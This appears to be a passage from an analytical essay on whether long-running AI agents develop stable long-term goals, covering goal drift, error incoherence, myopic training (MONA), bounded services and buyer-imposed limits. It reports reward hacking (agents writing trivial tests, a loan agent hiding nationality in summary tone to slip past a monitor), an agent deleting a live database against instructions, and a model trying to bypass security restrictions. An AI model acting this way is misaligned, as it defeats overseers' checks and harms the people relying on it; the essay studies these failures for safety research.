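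Inherited drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents were instructed to put insured patients first, while messages urged them to prioritise the most serious cases. Most models that took over from a drifting agent returned to their instructions. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

Resistance to drift can be bad for safety. An agent that sticks to a customer's goal under pressure might stick to a misaligned goal just as firmly, and be harder to correct. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long contexts currently limits the risk of deception.

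Saved notes can prevent some drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between agents whose goal is missing from later contexts and agents that still have the goal in context but lose track of what it refers to. Rereading a note solves the first problem. It doesn't help the sofa agent, which still has its goal but has lost the date when it should stop.

### Do long runs produce plans or accidents?

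A stable long-term aim requires consistent behaviour, and agents often become less consistent as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON to find out why. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions it requires. Finding and buying headphones online, for example, requires eight. They then made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one.

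The researchers collected over 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Another language model sorted the failures into seven types, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 attempts. As tasks grew longer, failures of planning and memory came to dominate. For example, an agent might divide a job into the wrong steps or forget a restriction given at the start.

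Small errors also compound. If each step depends on the one before, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. An agent like this would struggle to carry out a year-long plan of its own. But customers want agents that plan well and remember restrictions, so making agents more useful would also remove this obstacle.

Agents can fall short even when the goal is bounded and easy to state. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a fixed number of items from software projects. Claude Code and Codex completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of nine 100-item tasks in each condition.

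None of this shows whether the mistakes point in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separated systematic errors from random ones. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 makes a purely systematic error. One that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half makes a purely random error, because its average is correct. The study uses the standard formula

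error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers are scattered. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A model that alternates between 100 and 120 has a bias of 10 and a variance of 100, so half of its error is random.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random.

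Harder questions also take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, they were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results count against the idea that working for longer automatically makes models more single-minded. But the random share of error can rise even if systematic error doesn't fall. If systematic error stays at 10 units while random error grows from 10 to 30, the random share rises from 50% to 75%, and a model with a misaligned aim would pursue it as strongly as before.

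The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believed training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They warned that systematic error could dominate in more capable models if training rewards the wrong thing. They did not measure systematic error when models pursue open-ended goals.

Random mistakes are still an obstacle to a long plan, because one run may undo what another has done. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces the randomness, but an agent can't average actions that it can't take back. Notes reduce it differently, by having the agent reread the same aim at the start of every run. Persistent memory could therefore make a system more consistent than its model, but an error in the notes would also carry over into every run.

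### Is there a benchmark for keeping a goal?

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to mid-2026 and, in the literature it cites, finds no benchmark that tests whether an agent keeps its objective over hours or days. Popular tests such as SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, consist of separate, limited tasks.

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, November 2026) partly fills this gap. The researchers had agents build 108 video games, each from an empty folder. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model, and builds averaged about 1,000 model calls. The scaffold condensed the agent's context several times along the way. The researchers divided each log into quarters, and a language model judged whether a sample of actions from each quarter still served the task.

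For the three models with published results, between 96% and 100% of the sampled actions did. On the largest games, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at 100%, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 84.5% in the first quarter to 96.2% in the last. Most of Kimi K3's lapses across all the games broke rules about how to work, such as starting to write code when it should only have been planning.

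The games still had many faults, and the best model met less than two-thirds of the requirements in tests of the code. Bai and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to how the models checked their work. The older models in HORIZON often failed because they forgot things, so newer models seem to forget less, at least within one build.

Near the end of the largest games, only 91.4% of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions followed its original plan. Nearly all of the others still served the goal, often because a change in scope had been approved. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers have no standard way to distinguish goal drift from sensible adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives.

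Building a game also does little to test whether an agent keeps its goal. Nobody argued for a different goal or withdrew the original, and the study did not track how notes carried over into later jobs. A fuller benchmark would last for days, spread the work over separate runs, include instructions that expire, and count keeping a goal for too long as a failure. Suppose an agent received 100 instructions that each expired after four days and was still following all of them a month later. A benchmark that measured only goal retention would give it a perfect score, even though it should have stopped following every instruction weeks earlier.

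## Could short-sighted AI meet the same demand?

Short-sighted AI could do much of the long work customers want if someone can tell a good next step from a bad one before seeing where it leads. Researchers have tested a way to train such agents, but only in small experiments, and it reduces performance somewhat. Customers also want agents that stay within limits, though most of those limits restrict an agent's actions rather than its goals.

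Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically. An AI suggests a plan, then suggests further steps as events unfold. It cares only about the reward the person gives it for its latest suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to take control of that reward. If the person rewards only suggestions that lead towards the billion, the AI's best strategy is to make such suggestions. Carlsmith says it may be best to think of this AI as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short time horizon. None of them has a reason to gather power for later use, even though the person has a year-long objective.

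### When is a good step easy to recognise?

The example works only if good steps are easier to recognise than to invent. Someone who would never have thought of renting empty school kitchens to bakers can still look up the rents, phone three bakers and see that the idea makes sense.

However, training on approval makes good suggestions harder to recognize, because it selects for suggestions that look good. Suppose half of an adviser's suggestions are good, and the person approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Three-quarters of the approved suggestions are then good. But training the adviser to win approval changes the mixture it offers. If the person always approves bad ideas that come with confident market research, training will produce more of them.

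Carlsmith considers this a fairly mild failure. An AI that learns to win approval for plans that don't work will produce plans that look good but fail, not plans for an AI takeover. The danger is greater if the person approving the plans can't tell which ones are legal and ethical, because an approved plan could then involve seizing power.

He also lists four reasons for pessimism. People may be unable even to check some important tasks, such as building steerable nanotechnology, an example he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Developers may not be able to make a model care only about the short term, because they have little control over models' goals. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-sighted planner into a dangerous long-term one. Developers may also get better results by training models directly on long-term goals.

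Yudkowsky has said that such a planner is "one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. The command could start a loop that carries out each suggestion and asks for the next. Carlsmith agrees that this kind of conversion is a real worry, but replies that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, including well-aligned AI. Always-on agents already run in roughly this kind of loop. People can at least read and change the software that holds the long-range objective, as in Greenblatt's example of a company.

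Carlsmith thinks short-sighted models could do a lot of safety research, such as finding bugs and running short experiments. He still thinks people might well train models with long-term goals.

### Training on approval instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team behind the camera-blocking experiment, developed a training method on similar lines. They call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

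*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

With MONA, it learns to maximise

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the reward for the immediate result, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The agent can learn to take steps that help next month, but only if the overseer expects them to. The overseer must not base this judgement on what the action led to.

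Farquhar and colleagues proved that when a MONA agent chooses a step, it has an incentive to influence the immediate situation and the two rewards that come with it, but not any later situation or reward. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, so MONA addresses only cheating that takes several steps.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code. The table is based on the assumption that thorough and trivial tests both get full marks, and that the model's code passes 70% of thorough tests and every trivial one.

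| Reward | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| For writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| For the code, later | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credited to the test-writing step by ordinary training | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Credited to the test-writing step by MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests and MONA does not, and the experimental results fit this pattern. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. The size of the gains means little, because the researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

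In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points per decision.

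The ordinary agent exceeded that limit by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

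Both experiments had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about week-long projects, but they show how easily the overseer's independence can fail. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a fixed copy of the model got by finishing the job, the loan agent went back to cheating, because the tone of its summaries influenced the copy's decisions. A prediction market could have the same problem, since traders might foresee a high score without noticing that it would come from cheating.

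### What does short-sighted training cost?

Any performance MONA loses compared with an ideal long-term planner comes from the limits of the overseer's foresight. If a perfect overseer sets *r*ᴬ equal to the reward that the best possible continuation would bring, the agent chooses the same steps as that planner. If the overseer instead values each step by how well an expert would do from there, the agent performs at least as well as the expert.

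That loss could be large. A MONA agent misses strategies that people don't understand, including brilliant ones as well as harmful ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move top players first took for a blunder. A human overseer would probably have rated that move poorly, so Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested an imperfect overseer in the camera world. The rows for ordinary training and the perfect overseer come from the original team's data. In the last row, simple statistical models trained on examples of good and bad behaviour acted as the overseer.

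| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer prevented cheating, but it also prevented most of the useful work. Heath's best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. With longer training, the agent might have become useful or learned to cheat.

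Judging individual steps can also create new ways to cheat. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent by rewarding both good steps and the final result. Late in training, the agent kept gathering evidence and often delivered nothing. The software cut off 44.1% of its attempts before they were finished, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded. Phasing out the step rewards early in training fixed this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three kinds of task, compared with 0.559 when trained on results alone. On a fourth kind, it improved by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on results alone.

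This was not MONA, and the step judgements may have been poor. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that step rewards are safe to maximise only if the actions they favour most are also among the best for the final result. A score based only on the latest observation can fail this condition because it ignores earlier evidence. Even so, the video developers responded by letting the final result take over from the step judgements, and a company that cared only about performance would probably do the same.

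### Could many bounded services do the job?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler questioned the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed a growing collection of AI services instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said he expected such services to automate nearly all human tasks piece by piece, including the research that improves AI.

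This proposal concerns bounded goals more than short-sighted ones. "Move these payroll records by 30 June for under $2,000" limits the scope, time and spending, but the deadline could be months away. In a retrospective four years later, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler thought the model fitted language models quite well. Today's products partly fit it, since even an always-on agent works in short runs, each with a definite task.

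Services are a poorer substitute when the customer wants an outcome without managing the work. A shop owner can buy bookkeeping, advertising and stock control as separate services, but someone still has to decide what the shop should sell. A customer who asks an agent just to make money leaves that decision to the agent.

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI would have little advantage in long-term strategic decisions. They compared a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to one that AI runs entirely. An engineer's work can be judged on its own merits, but a ten-year strategy can't be judged with confidence until someone has tried it. They also argued that the world is so unpredictable over long periods that extra intelligence soon stops helping, just as better weather models barely improve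 forecasts for distant dates.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army tests of cognitive ability. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that companies would choose cleverer leaders if raw intelligence mattered most for long-range decisions. This is weak evidence about AI, because it compares people within a narrow range of ability and may not apply to a system far outside that range.

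Barak and Edelman's argument is compatible with agents finishing week-long tasks, because they count a goal as long-term only if it requires planning on the scale of a plot to take over the world. By that definition, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification are short-term goals, however many days they take. Barak and Edelman predicted the progress in coding, and agents' weaker performance at planning, in OpenAI's research and in running real businesses, fits their view so far. But nobody appears to have run the contest between the two companies, and agents have improved at nearly everything else.

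Their doubts about reinforcement learning have held up less well. They expected the useful signal to shrink exponentially as tasks got longer, because any step might lead to a dead end. If each step had a 1% chance of doing so, only about one attempt in 1,600 would get through 733 turns without hitting one, and 733 turns was the average length of KLong's attempts after imitation training. Yet KLong improved with reinforcement learning on attempts lasting hours. A coding agent can undo most of its mistakes, and imitation training had already taught KLong to work for that long.

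Barak and Edelman also anticipated the MONA experiment with their example of an AI software developer that writes the tests for its own later work. They said the AI wouldn't sabotage a test to make future tasks easier, because its training rewarded each task separately. In the MONA experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that a model rewarded separately for each step behaved well. But when training added the rewards together, as ordinary long-task training does, the model wrote useless tests. Barak and Edelman's reassurance therefore depends on separate rewards, and demand for longer tasks encourages companies to abandon them.

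### What limits do buyers want?

Most companies that used agents a year ago supervised them closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on interviews and a survey of people who build agents, found that 68% of agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Nearly half took fewer than five, according to The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*. The 2026 version of the study surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work.

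It's unclear how long this preference will last. If companies intervene after ten steps because agents make mistakes, they will intervene less as agents improve. Some experienced Claude Code users have stopped approving every action, which suggests that this happens. Anthropic also says in its guide to always-on agents that some customers want to make their existing agents more proactive.

Customers' dislike of agents that exceed their instructions should last longer, because a more capable agent can do more damage. Splunk's *How To Benchmark Autonomous AI Agents Effectively* describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives in July 2025, despite explicit instructions to get human approval. Developers face the same problem with their own agents. OpenAI temporarily stopped staff from using a long-running model that had tried to bypass security restrictions,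 according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*.

Liability gives buyers another reason to set limits. Suppose the furniture shop has to pay for anything its agent orders. If the shop caps spending at £500 a day and a manager checks the orders every Monday, a week of bad orders can cost at most £3,500. The shop has reason to want that cap even if the agent rarely makes mistakes, because without it the shop wouldn't know how much it could lose. No public survey appears to show how much liability affects the limits buyers choose.

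None of these limits requires a short run. An agent could work for a month under a spending cap, and a stopping rule could be "stop when all the records match" instead of "stop at six o'clock". Demand for limits therefore favours bounded objectives more than myopic ones.

### Do limits change what a model wants?

A limit can be an instruction, a barrier in the software or a habit from training, and only training changes the model itself.

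Instructions can lose their effect during long runs. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that break a safety rule they received many turns earlier, even though nobody is trying to trick them. GPT-5.5 did this at a rate of 11.5%.

They also proved that an agent will almost surely break a rule eventually if the risk at each step doesn't fall fast enough. With a constant risk of 0.1% per action, an agent has a 63% chance of breaking the rule within 1,000 actions and a 99% chance within 5,000. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves after every action, the total risk stays below 0.2%, however long the agent runs. Instructions alone are therefore a worse safeguard for longer runs.

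In Shen and colleagues' remedy, software reminds the agent of the rules that apply, so that it proposes fewer forbidden actions, and a separate check blocks any it still proposes. Only the reminder affects what the agent tries to do in that run.

Suppose two agents work for a shop whose system blocks refunds above £50. One never tries to pay more without approval. The other tries to pay £80, fails, and splits the refund into two payments of £40. The agents have the same permissions but different aims. A record of blocked attempts would help to tell them apart, although an agent that knows about the limit may not test it.

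Buyers can rarely do more than this, because 70% of the agents in the production study relied on prompting an existing model without retraining it. Developers can also train the model itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes "staying within bounds" and controlling side effects (OpenAI, 2025). *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target in OpenAI's test, which suggests that training can produce this behaviour.

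Such training could give a model a lasting respect for limits, or only a habit of obeying the kinds of limits it saw in training. Neither would make it short-sighted. A company treasurer who never makes a payment without a second signature may still plan for the company's next decade. If developers succeed, fewer models might misuse power even as more care about the distant future.

### Would developers accept the cost?

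Developers already use a form of short-sighted training when they train chatbots on ratings of single replies, which Farquhar and colleagues say closely resembles MONA. But the step-by-step feedback that Chen and colleagues surveyed for long tasks doesn't make training short-sighted if developers still credit early steps with later rewards. In MONA's main experiments, short-sighted and far-sighted training used the same feedback and differed only in whether early steps got credit for later rewards.

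In a discussion of MONA, someone asked why companies hadn't adopted it if it worked. Rohin Shah, one of its creators, didn't want to speculate publicly, but said he could suggest improvements to any AI lab. He added that MONA usually lowers the measured reward, and that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first.

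Reward hacking has since become more serious. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, but the increased severity weakens one of Shah's reasons for waiting.

A developer that switched to short-sighted agents could still lose customers to competitors. Suppose a customer checks 100 pieces of work from each of two agents. The ordinary agent passes 90 checks but cheated on a third of those, leaving 60 good results. The short-sighted agent passes 75 and cheated on none, so it is the better product but looks worse on the checks. Only customers who can detect the cheating have a reason to choose it. Where the checks are reliable, as they often are in coding, the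 ordinary agent may be better. Coding is also where demand for long runs is strongest.

Approving every step also costs money. If a developer runs 10,000 attempts of 733 turns each, the overseer must make more than 7 million judgements, which would cost about $73,000 at a cent each. People would charge far more. Shah suggests having an ordinary language model make the judgements, or combining perhaps a hundred small actions, such as clicks, into one step. The best step is the largest one the overseer can judge accurately. For an always-on agent, that might be a single run of a few minutes.

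A developer could then use MONA for customer service, where results are hard to score, and ordinary training for coding. But if one model does both jobs, using MONA for customer service may not undo whatever goals the model learned from its coding training.
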